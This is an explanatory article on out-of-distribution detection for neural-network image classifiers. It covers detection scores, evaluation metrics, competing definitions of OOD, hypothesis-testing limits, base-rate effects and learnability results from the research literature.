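# Comparing one image with a distribution of training data: the uncertainty in out-of-distribution detection for neural networks

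## What it means to check one image against training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether each new input to a machine-learning system came from the same source as the system's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, usually with no entry for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without a check it will label the selfie as a dish.

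By one account, the term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2017, although statisticians had worked on outliers for decades before. The problem arises because developers normally train and test a network under a closed-world assumption, which is that every image it receives will come from the same distribution as the training images. Outside the laboratory, darkness, dirty lenses and new kinds of object can all break this assumption.

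### From camera to decision

Suppose a car's camera photographs a traffic sign. The network turns the pixels into a long list of intermediate numbers, called features, and turns those into one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as the probabilities of the labels. The network might give 0.97 to "speed limit 50".

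The check runs alongside the classifier and uses the image, the features or the logits to compute a score, a single number for how unusual the image is. One simple score is the maximum softmax probability, here 0.97, with low values counting as unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this score still competes with far more elaborate ones. Another score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, after correcting for how widely the training features spread in each direction.

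A score becomes a decision once somebody picks a cut-off. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes the rule for an image *x*, a network *f* and a threshold λ, with higher scores meaning more unusual:

$$g(x, f) = \begin{cases} 0 \;\text{(accept)} & \text{if } s(x, f) < \lambda \\ 1 \;\text{(flag)} & \text{if } s(x, f) \ge \lambda \end{cases}$$

Engineers can set λ with a calibration set of ordinary images that they kept out of training. If the check accepts the image, "speed limit 50" goes to the car's speed controller. If the check flags the image, the car needs another response, such as alerting a human operator to step in or switching to a safe fallback strategy with reduced performance (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*).

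### The vocabulary, and how to count errors

The training distribution is the probability distribution that developers assume their training images came from. They can't observe it directly and have only a finite sample from it. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it came from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it came from another source. A check is wrong if it flags an ID image (a false alarm) or accepts an OOD image (a miss).

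A source of images can differ from the training distribution in what its images show or only in how they look. In covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct labels stay the same, as when a network trained on daytime photographs of signs is used at night, when brightness and contrast differ. Semantic shift occurs when the images show something the network has no label for, such as a new kind of sign. Yang and colleagues explain that most detection research aims at semantic shift because people usually want a network to keep giving correct labels under covariate shift, but to give no label for a class it wasn't trained on.

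Researchers can measure a check by its FPR@95, the share of OOD images it accepts when set to accept 95% of ID images. Suppose a check gives twenty ID images the scores 1 to 20, and five OOD images the scores 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. To accept 95% of the ID images, it must accept every score up to 19. The ID image at 20 is then a false alarm, and the OOD images at 12.5 and 18.5 are misses, so the FPR@95 is two out of five, or 40%.

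AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more unusual score than a random ID image. The example has 100 such pairs, and the OOD image has the higher score in 89 of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation 1. Even with an AUROC of 0.89, the check in the example lets through two in five OOD images.

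The meaning of "false positive rate" (FPR) depends on which class counts as positive. Yang and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so for them an accepted outside image is a false positive. Hodge and colleagues call the same error a false negative, so "miss" is a clearer name for it.

Real checks often do worse than the invented one. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks that label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For scores computed from the logits, the average FPR@95 was over 60%. Even when the AUROC is high, the scores of the two groups can overlap. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then fed it Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The score was the entropy of the label probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many labels. The AUROC was 0.97, but some clothes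 still got very low entropy and some malformed digits got high entropy. Even in this beginner's exercise, an image whose score falls where the two groups overlap could have come from either one.

### Two questions that sound alike

Once we choose a distance measure, we can calculate the distance between two images exactly, without estimating anything. For example, we could subtract the images pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A different measure may give a very different number. A photograph and a copy of it shifted sideways by a few pixels can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel but close together in a network's features.

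Checking whether an image belongs to a distribution is different from comparing two images, because a distribution is a rule for producing images and the image is a single product of some rule. If a die lands on four, it could be a fair die or one that lands on four every time, and you can't tell which from that roll alone. Similarly, a picture of an empty stretch of grey road could have come from the camera that supplied the training images or from another camera in another country, and the picture could be identical pixel for pixel.

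"In-distribution" (ID) describes where an image came from, and its pixels are only evidence of that origin. The detector in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which deals with neural networks for tables of data, fits this usage because it sets its threshold on batches of "known-ID data" sampled from the ID distribution. Defining a region of in-distribution points requires an arbitrary cut-off, such as a minimum density or a maximum distance from the data. Researchers still disagree about which definition of OOD to use.

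Li and colleagues classify the common methods by what each one tests. Feature-based methods test whether the image's features lie far from those of the training images. Logit-based methods test whether the network has high uncertainty about which of its labels to assign. Neither tests whether the image came from a different distribution, and the answers can differ. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane has the feature the network uses to tell them apart. Li and colleagues call the use of such classifiers for detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise". That seems too strong as a practical verdict, since the results of these methods can still correlate well with the right answer, and on some test sets they do. But the correlation has to be shown case by case, because it does not follow from the definition.

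### Five gaps between a score and a source

A single image gives little evidence about the distribution it came from. *TSRE* (2025) treats out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a hypothesis test on one sample. The null hypothesis is that the image is in-distribution, and the check rejects it when the image's score falls in a chosen region. Statistical tests normally gain strength from repeated observations, but this test has only one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on an earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues to show how much this limits the check. If many different images share the same score, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the training distribution, and the check flags images from both at the same rate. Suppose a picture and its mirror image always get the same score, and the training distribution produces left-facing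 and right-facing animals equally often. The check then can't detect a source that produces only the left-facing ones, no matter how many images it scores.

**The distribution is known only from a finite sample.** Valdenegro-Toro describes training sets with "holes", such as a collection of cats and dogs that lacks certain breeds. Even random sampling can leave holes. If one in 10,000 images from the training distribution shows a particular breed, a random sample of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing none. A new image of that breed may then resemble nothing in the training set, even though it comes from the training distribution. A larger sample reduces the holes but doesn't eliminate them, and Hodge and colleagues doubt that any realistic training set could capture every scenario.

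"Some other source" could be any distribution other than the training one, and the best score depends on which it is. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that treats high values as unusual gets an AUROC of 0.92. If the OOD values are centred on −2 instead, the same rule gets 0.08, far worse than guessing. A rule that treats any value far from 0 as unusual gets 0.86 in both cases. This is lower than 0.92 because the rule doesn't assume which side of 0 the OOD values are on.

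On image benchmarks, too, a detector's performance depends on the outside source, and so does which of two detectors is better. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists results for many detectors on five outside collections. The maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.72 on SSB-hard and 0.88 on the nature photographs of iNaturalist. ViM, which combines features with logits, scores higher than the maximum softmax probability on pictures of textures (0.98 against 0.82) but lower on SSB-hard (0.66 against 0.72).

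Training the check on examples of outside images can make it look more reliable than it is. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to known OOD collections, then tested them on fresh images from a collection used in the fitting and on a collection left out of it. With CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, as the ID data, a linear detector on the network's features reached 0.95 on the first test and 0.75 on the second. A score with no fitting reached 0.81, so on this benchmark the fitted detector did worse than one that had seen no outside images. Most of its apparent gain came from recognising the particular collection.

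**The result depends on how the check represents the image.** A score computed from features can use only the information those features retain. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Features from a much larger network help with some images and fail on others. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and found that CLIP did poorly on specialised industrial pictures.

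Estimating the density of the training distribution does not settle whether an image is unusual, because density depends on the coordinates used. Density is the probability per unit of volume around an image. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is more unusual than another. If we record the square of the measurement instead, the density becomes 5 at the point that was 0.1 and about 0.56 at the point that was 0.9. The first value now looks nine times as ordinary as the second, though the source has not changed.

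**The training distribution may not match the operating context.** The operating context is the set of real conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its makers have argued that it is safe. Engineers specify it as the operational design domain (ODD), with limits on conditions such as rainfall and wind speed. The training distribution is whatever process produced the training images.

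Hodge and colleagues draw the relation as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is the world, meaning everything the system could encounter. C, the ODD, lies inside W, though the two are the same for a car meant to drive anywhere. M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, lies inside C and has holes, labelled B, where the model fails because of its structure or training. The examples come from a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market.

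| Region | Example | Inside the ODD? | From the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese traffic sign | No | No |
| In C, outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Yes | Yes, but seldom |
| B, a hole in M | A sign the model failed to learn because developers chose the training settings with the best overall results | Yes | Yes |

The last column, which is not part of Hodge and colleagues' diagram, shows a difference in how the term "out-of-distribution" is used. They call the rare sign and the unlearned sign out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Both signs are in-distribution under the definition based on an image's source, because the process that produced the training images also produces them. A perfect check against the training distribution would therefore accept the unlearned sign, and the network would then misread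 it.

An image can also be in-distribution but outside the operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues ask developers to keep data from outside the ODD out of the training set, which matters because large image collections usually include conditions that a given product isn't designed for. If photographs of snowy roads get into the training set of a car that its makers have cleared only for dry weather, a snowy road is in-distribution. The check will accept it, and the car will drive in conditions for which nobody has argued that it is safe.

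## What a single observation can show about its source

Researchers disagree over how to define an OOD image. D'Angelo and Henning point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) that without a mathematical definition, nobody can prove that a detector works under assumptions that others could verify. People who design detectors often start from an intuition and choose a score to match it, then define OOD images as whatever the score flags.

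### Competing definitions

Under the definition by source, every image is either ID or OOD, but it is hard to establish which. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training images themselves are unambiguously ID. Researchers usually get around this by assuming that the test images packaged with a training set are ID.

Another definition uses density. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, who work on text, write the set of OOD inputs as

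$$\mathbb{O} = \{x : p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon\}$$

where $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the density of the training distribution and ε is a cut-off. This applies to a single input, and anyone who knew the density could look up the answer. But rare images from the training distribution also have low density. Li and colleagues call such images outliers and keep them separate from OOD images, because a rare image does not mean that the source has changed.

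D'Angelo and Henning warn that a density cut-off may also accept images from a region that has a high density but such a tiny volume that the training distribution has practically no probability there. If we draw 10,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and treat them as one point, the density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. Yet nearly all such points lie between 97 and 103 units from the centre. Information theorists handle this with the typical set, which contains the outcomes whose average log-density is close to the average for the distribution. D'Angelo and Henning object that a criterion based on typicality would have to judge sets of points instead of individual ones.

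A third option is to call an image OOD if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of images the distribution can produce. This definition also applies to one image and needs no cut-off, but nobody knows the support for images from a real camera. The region enclosed by the training images is a poor substitute. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that in high-dimensional data even ordinary test images almost never fall inside it. Also, if natural photographs occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, a little noise can push a photograph off that surface and so outside the support, but D'Angelo and Henning doubt that such a picture is clearly OOD.

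Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work and wrote one for *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Their definition applies to a whole distribution, which is OOD if, for every share below 100%, some region of image-label pairs holds more than that share of it and none of the training distribution. Their example is a distribution of car pictures, for a network trained on animals. To sort individual images, they use a simpler rule, under which an image is OOD if its correct label is not one of the network's labels. A blurry picture of a dog is therefore still in-distribution for a network that has the label "dog".

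Researchers sometimes switch between these definitions within a paragraph. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) defines OOD images as those with labels outside the training list, then describes the task as deciding which of two distributions an image belongs to. The two definitions can classify the same image differently. For example, a photo of a dog taken with an unfamiliar camera comes from another source but has a label on the training list.

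Other definitions depend on the network. As an alternative to their main definition, Yang and colleagues define OOD images as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Guérin and colleagues prefer a separate name for this idea, and call an image out-of-model-scope if the network's answer for it is wrong. This definition is precise and applies to a single image, but an image's status can change when developers retrain the network, and checking it requires the correct answer, which a system in use doesn't have.

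Guérin and colleagues also show how hard it is to decide when a gradual change makes an image out-of-distribution (OOD). They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded a network's accuracy. It was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At a factor of 2 the images look different, but the network still labels most of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues accept that a set of images could be unambiguously called OOD when accuracy on it falls below a fixed level, but point out that this is a property of the set. The criterion can't be applied to a single image, because the network is either right or wrong about it.

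Valentin argues in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), a master's thesis, that "out-of-distribution" is often a misnomer because it is unclear which distribution to check against. The thesis considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position and angle on a runway from a camera image. Suppose an eagle appears in the corner of an otherwise ordinary picture, and no training image contained an eagle. The definitions treat the picture differently:

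| An image is OOD if... | What we need to know | The eagle picture |
|---|---|---|
| another source produced it | where the picture came from | ID if the process behind the training images produced it |
| its density is low | the density and a cut-off | depends on the cut-off |
| it lies outside the support | every picture the training process could produce | ID if an eagle could have flown past during training flights |
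| it has no correct answer of the kind the network gives | what the picture shows | ID, because the aircraft still has a position and an angle |
| the network gets it wrong | the correct position and angle | ID if the network's estimate is right |

A finite training set may contain no eagles even if the training distribution includes them. Their absence therefore doesn't support Valentin's claim that the picture could never have come from that distribution. But the practical point holds, since an engineer would expect the network to handle the eagle.

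Valentin's definition imagines training many versions of the network, with different random starting points or designs. An image is in-distribution if it has a correct answer, the versions agree closely on it, and their stated uncertainty is very likely to be well calibrated, meaning it matches how often they are wrong. Calibration is hard to establish for one image because it concerns frequencies. Valentin estimates that testing it on a group of similar images takes about 10,000 samples, for a 10% margin of error and less than a 1% chance of rejecting a well-calibrated model. Agreement is easier to measure but can mislead. The thesis gives the example of linear models that all fit the same data and still agree far from it, where they may all be wrong.

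*What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) argues that researchers should specify which kind of OOD data they mean. It criticises the standard definition, difference in distribution, because its ambiguity can lead people to mistake limited results for general progress. Farquhar and Gal propose four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. These types help to describe a test collection or an expected change in conditions, but they can't be used to classify a single image, since all four are distributions.

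### What a p-value measures

Suppose we define ID by source and test the null hypothesis that an image is ID. The p-value is the probability that an ID image would get a score at least as unusual as the one observed. For simplicity, let each "image" be a single number. ID values follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and high values count as unusual. A value of 2 has a p-value of 0.023, because 2.3% of ID values are 2 or higher.

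If the check flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will flag 5% of ID images. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, that is an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. With real images, developers can estimate the p-value by ranking the new score among the scores of calibration images.

The probability that the image is ID depends partly on what else could have produced it and how often, so the p-value alone does not determine it. Suppose the only other source is N(1,1), a bell curve of the same width centred on 1, and half of all images come from each source. A value of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely under N(1,1) as under the ID distribution, so an image with that value has an 18% probability of being ID. If only one image in 1,000 comes from the other source, the probability rises to 99.6%, although the p-value is 0.023 in both cases.

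A high p-value also doesn't show that an image is ID. A value of 0 has a p-value of 0.5, but if the two sources are equally common, there is a 38% chance that it came from N(1,1).

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, reverse the test so that the system abstains by default. For each new image, they find the held-out images with the most similar features at every layer of the network, then test whether the distances to one class are shorter on average than the distances to another. The null hypothesis is that no class is closer, so the system assigns a label only if the p-value is small. It also abstains if the image lies too far from the class it would assign. Abstaining by default suits medical uses, where, in their example, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is deadlier than the reverse.

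These tests use many distances, but every distance involves the same new image. Using more neighbours improves the estimate of where that image lies among the known images, but the test still has only one observation from the new image's source.

### The best test needs a named alternative

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to choose between two fully specified sources. The best score is the likelihood ratio, the density of the outside source at the image divided by the density of the training distribution there:

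$$LR(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the images with the highest likelihood ratios gives the lowest possible miss rate for a given false-alarm rate. Zhang and Wischik (2022) add in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that ranking images by this ratio gives the highest possible AUROC.

To calculate the likelihood ratio, we need to specify the outside source, because its density is the numerator. If in-distribution values follow N(0,1) and values from the outside source follow N(1,1), the ratio is $e^{x - 1/2}$. This rises with *x*, so the best test flags high values.

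Zhang and Wischik consider a harder case, in which the outside source has the same centre as the training distribution but a much smaller spread. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the density at 0 is ten times as high under the outside source, so the best test flags values close to 0. A test that flags values far from 0 would give a value of exactly 0 a p-value of 1, the most ordinary result possible. They argue that this is why a density model fitted to small photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher densities to pictures of house numbers.

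Developers can set the false-alarm rate without specifying where outside images come from, because that rate depends only on the training distribution. The miss rate depends on the source of the outside images, so a promise to catch 95% of them is meaningful only if developers specify that source.

Designers of detectors rarely have a density for outside images, but Zhang and Wischik show that many common scores are likelihood ratios that use an assumed density in its place. Flagging images with low density under the training distribution is the best test if outside images are spread evenly over the whole space, an idea they trace to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Some researchers instead adjust the training density for how well a file-compression program can shrink the image, which is equivalent to assuming an outside density that is higher for simple images.

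The entropy of the label probabilities corresponds to a stranger stand-in, the training distribution reweighted towards images whose predicted labels are uncertain. Zhang and Wischik say they don't know what such a distribution would look like. This stand-in is clearly a poor model of new kinds of object, because it gives no probability to images that the training distribution can't produce. Entropy can still work as a score, but the lemma justifies using it only if the real outside source resembles the stand-in.

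No single-image check can work against every outside source, so one response is to consider fewer sources. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) considers only outside sources whose images differ in meaning from the training images. This excludes some cases where detection is impossible, such as a source that produces the same images as the training source but at different frequencies. Many possible sources remain, each with its own best test.

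### A limit on every check

Even someone who knew both distributions exactly would make mistakes about an image's source if the two sources could produce the same images. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions determines how many. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the two sources' probabilities of producing an image in the set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same image.

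Let *A* be the set of images that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is $P_{\text{in}}(A)$ and the miss rate is $1 - P_{\text{out}}(A)$. Adding them gives

$$P_{\text{in}}(A) + 1 - P_{\text{out}}(A) = 1 - \big[P_{\text{out}}(A) - P_{\text{in}}(A)\big] \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

The last step holds because the difference in brackets can't exceed TV. A check reaches this limit if it flags exactly the images that are more likely under the outside source.

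Suppose two road cameras in different countries each produce pictures of empty grey road 60% of the time, and each such picture is equally probable under both cameras. Their other pictures always reveal the country. The total variation distance between the two cameras' distributions is then 0.4, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 60%. A check with 5% false alarms will miss at least 55% of the pictures from the foreign camera. More training data or a better network would not help. A second kind of evidence, such as a satellite position recorded with each picture, could help because the combined observations would overlap less.

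The formal definition in OpenOOD does not remove the problem for a check that receives only the image. The definition requires a TV of 1, so N(1,1) is not OOD relative to N(0,1), because every range of values has some probability under both. But Zhang and colleagues state it for pairs of images and labels. If one collection labels a photograph "husky" and another labels the identical photograph "wolf", the two pairs are different. Two collections with no labels in common therefore always meet the definition, even if they contain the same photographs, in which case no check could separate them using the images alone.

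Li and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in real networks. They took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each outside collection, trained a linear classifier on both ID and outside features. An ordinary detector is not trained on the outside examples. On the harder collections, the classifier still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses. The result also applies only to the features, which may have lost differences that were present in the pixels.

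For many pairs of sources, however, the limit is no obstacle, because a photograph contains thousands of pixel values and a small difference that recurs across them can add up. Suppose an outside camera shifts each of 10,000 independent pixel values by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is too small to detect from any single pixel, but if the two cameras are equally common, the best test on the whole image is wrong only about three times in ten million. Real pixels are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a related idea. It converts one image into a collection of values that should look like random noise if the image is ID, then tests whether they do. The test controls the false-alarm rate without any OOD examples.

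### One draw and many

A single draw can leave considerable doubt about its source, even in the simple case of N(0,1) against N(1,1). If both sources are equally common, the best rule is to choose N(1,1) whenever the value exceeds 0.5, the midpoint between the means. This rule errs on 31% of draws. The total variation distance (TV) between the sources is 0.38, so the false alarm and miss rates of any rule must add up to at least 62%. This rule reaches that minimum, with both rates at 31%.

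Suppose *n* independent draws are known to come from the same source. The likelihood ratio of the group is the product of the individual ratios, so the best rule depends only on the average of the draws, again with a cut-off of 0.5. The average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the error rate falls to $\Phi(-\sqrt{n}/2)$, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

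| Draws in the group | Error rate of the best rule | Misses if we allow 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 74% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 0.04% |

The two distributions overlap just as much as before. The improvement comes entirely from seeing more draws from the same source, and it depends on the draws being independent. Twenty-five consecutive frames from a parked car may be almost identical and so provide little more information than one.

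Averaging also requires every draw in the group to come from the same source. If one draw in a group of 25 comes from N(1,1) and the other 24 from N(0,1), the expected average rises by only 0.04. The rule then flags the group 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% when all 25 come from N(0,1). Averaging can therefore reveal a dirty lens, which affects every picture, but it will usually miss one strange object on an otherwise normal drive.

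A group can be tested without a named alternative. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), for example, tests whether a batch of images fits a model of the training distribution. But the result for the batch doesn't show whether each image in it fits. If 25 values average 0.9, they almost certainly came from N(1,1) rather than N(0,1), yet one of them may be −0.3, an ordinary value for N(0,1).

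### What a flag means when outside images are rare

Suppose a check has a 5% false-alarm rate, detects 95% of images from outside the training distribution, and is run on a stream in which one image in 1,000 is outside. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are outside, and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 in-distribution images, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged images are outside, so a flagged image has about a 1.9% chance of being outside.

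Zhang and Wischik give the general formula. If α is the share of images that come from outside, then

$$P(\text{outside} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha \, LR(x)}}$$

The same arithmetic applies if we know only that the check flagged the image. A flag is 19 times as likely for an outside image as for an ID one (95% against 5%), so we replace the ratio with 19, set α to 0.001 and again get a 1.9% probability that the image is from outside, up from 0.1% before the flag. If the check accepts the image, the probability falls to about one in 19,000. These figures are averages, and an image with an extreme score may deserve much more suspicion than one just past the threshold.

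The probability that a flagged image comes from outside the training distribution depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all images that come from outside. With the same check, that probability is 16% if one image in 100 comes from outside and 68% if one in ten does. If only one in 1,000 does, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, without losing any detections, before a flagged image was more likely to be outside than inside.

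Once the check is in use, nobody knows the base rate or the detection rate. Developers can measure a detection rate on outside images that they chose, but the images that arrive later may come from somewhere else. They can't work out either rate from the number of flags. In the example, the check flagged 5,090 of 100,000 images. It would have flagged the same number if 1,800 images had been outside and it had detected only 10% of them, with 180 correct flags and 4,910 false alarms. It would then have missed 1,620 outside images instead of five.

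People could inspect the flagged images and count how many are really outside, which would help to tell 95 from 180. To find the outside images that the check missed, they would have to search the 94,910 images it accepted. Even then, they could recognise an outside image only if it showed something that the training source could not have produced.

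## When detection can be learned, and how the answer depends on representation

Anyone who knew the densities of both sources could derive the best possible check. Developers have only a sample from one source, so they need to know whether a check trained on that sample will approach the best one as the sample grows. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used learning theory to study this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds results for AUROC.

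### What one source can teach a learner

A learner here is any procedure that takes *n* labelled ID images and picks one rule from a fixed collection, such as all the rules that a neural network of a given design can express. The rule should give each ID image its correct label and put every outside image into one extra class. If a share α of the images in use comes from outside, the average error of a rule *h*, called its risk, is

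$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its average errors on ID and outside images. Detection is learnable for a set of possible source pairs if, as *n* grows, the learner's expected risk approaches the lowest risk of any rule in the collection. A single rate of approach has to hold for every pair in the set and, because the learner doesn't know α, for every value of α. A proof that detection is not learnable therefore rules out a guarantee for the whole set, but a learner may still do well on many of the pairs.

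Overlap between the sources rules out such a guarantee. Take the two road cameras from the previous section, which produce the same pictures of empty grey road 60% of the time. If one image in 100 comes from the foreign camera, the best rule accepts grey road and misclassifies 0.6% of all images. If 99 in 100 come from the foreign camera, the best rule flags grey road, and accepting it would misclassify 59.4% of all images. The training images all come from the home camera, so their distribution is the same in both cases and gives the learner no basis for choosing between the rules.

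Fang and colleagues turn this conflict into a test. Detection is learnable for one pair of sources, with α unknown, only if

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every α, where "inf" means the lowest value that rules in the collection can approach. The right side lets us choose a different rule for each kind of image. It is zero if one rule makes no errors on ID images and another makes none on outside images, which flagging everything achieves. With overlap, the left side is above zero, because every single rule gets some of the shared images wrong. For the two cameras and α = 0.5, it is 0.3. It follows that no learner has a guarantee for the set of all source pairs, unless every rule in the collection draws the same line between inside and outside.

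AUROC doesn't depend on α, but a similar conflict can arise when there are two possible outside sources. In the earlier example, where outside values are centred on either 2 or −2, no single score achieves the best possible AUROC against both sources. ID values can't be used to tell which source will occur.

Detection can be learnable despite overlap if the learner is given α, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The errors on shared images remain, but the learner can find the rule that makes the fewest.

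We could also assume that the sources never overlap, but that alone doesn't make detection learnable. Learning theorists measure the richness of a collection of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of both classes, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Fang and colleagues prove that it doesn't here, if the rules can accept infinitely many points and can flag any given point. Outside images may lie among the ID images in a pattern too intricate for any rule in the collection to separate them.

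For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable by a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. For example, there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour. A detector can then simply flag every image that is not in the training set. This rule never accepts an outside image, and its false alarms become rare once the training set contains nearly every image the source produces, which will never happen for photographs.

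Some other conditions are less extreme. If only finitely many training distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when each of them has a rule that is nearly the best both at handling ID images and at catching every outside source that could accompany that distribution. Fang and colleagues also study pairs of sources that together cover a fixed region with a density that is never too low or too high. Outside images then can't be concentrated in a tiny gap, and ID images must fill whatever the outside images leave empty. If the collection of rules is not too rich and contains one that makes no errors, detection is learnable, and the excess risk shrinks at close to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To use this result for photographs, however, we would have to specify the region the two sources cover together, which already describes much of the outside source.

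Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Sample sizes fixed in advance, and sample sizes left open

Fang and colleagues require one sample size that works for every pair of sources in the set. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker kind, non-uniform learnability, in which the learner keeps drawing ID images until it has enough. The learner must eventually stop with a rule that meets the required error rate, but it may need far more images for some sources than for others.

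Their basic procedure accepts an image only if no outside source consistent with the assumptions and the sample could have produced it. For example, suppose developers know that outside images always lie more than a distance τ from anything the training source can produce. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training image. This rule never accepts an outside image, and its false-alarm rate falls as the sample grows. The learner can measure that rate on fresh ID images and stop when it is low enough, without any outside images.

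No sample size fixed in advance is large enough for every source with such a gap. If the training source produced a million widely separated clusters of images, a sample of 1,000 would miss nearly all of them. A fixed size is enough if the ID images lie in a region of known maximum width. Suppose each image is a single number between 0 and 10, and τ is 1. The range splits into ten intervals of length 1, and the rule accepts a whole interval if it contains at least one training value. With 1,000 training values, the expected false-alarm rate is below 0.4% for any training distribution on that range.

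The same argument is not useful in high dimensions. If each item consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 10, we need 10^200 small boxes instead of the ten intervals. Real images may occupy very few of those boxes, but that is a further assumption.

Garov and Chaudhuri's results for different assumptions are as follows:

| Assumption about the sources | Learnable with an open-ended sample? | Learnable with a fixed sample size? |
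|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| Outside images are more than τ away | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| They don't overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the training distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

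Detection can't always be learned, even when ID and outside values never overlap. Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outside values are all near 5. At some point the learner must stop sampling and accept most of the range from 0 to 1. Now suppose instead that the ID values are only a trillion points scattered over that range, and the outside values are a trillion other points scattered among them. After a few thousand draws, the learner will almost certainly have seen no repeats, so it can't tell this case from the first. It will stop and accept most of the outside values. A learner that draws more samples before stopping fails in the same way if there are enough points.

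Smoothness helps because it limits how much probability one source can have very close to the other. Convexity helps because a convex region contains every line segment between its points, so the learner can accept everything enclosed by the sample. This fails if nearly all ID values lie on the edge of a disc, since new values on the edge fall outside the polygon formed by the old ones. Requiring a density rules out that case, because the edge then has zero probability. But the open-ended sample may have to be very large, especially in high dimensions.

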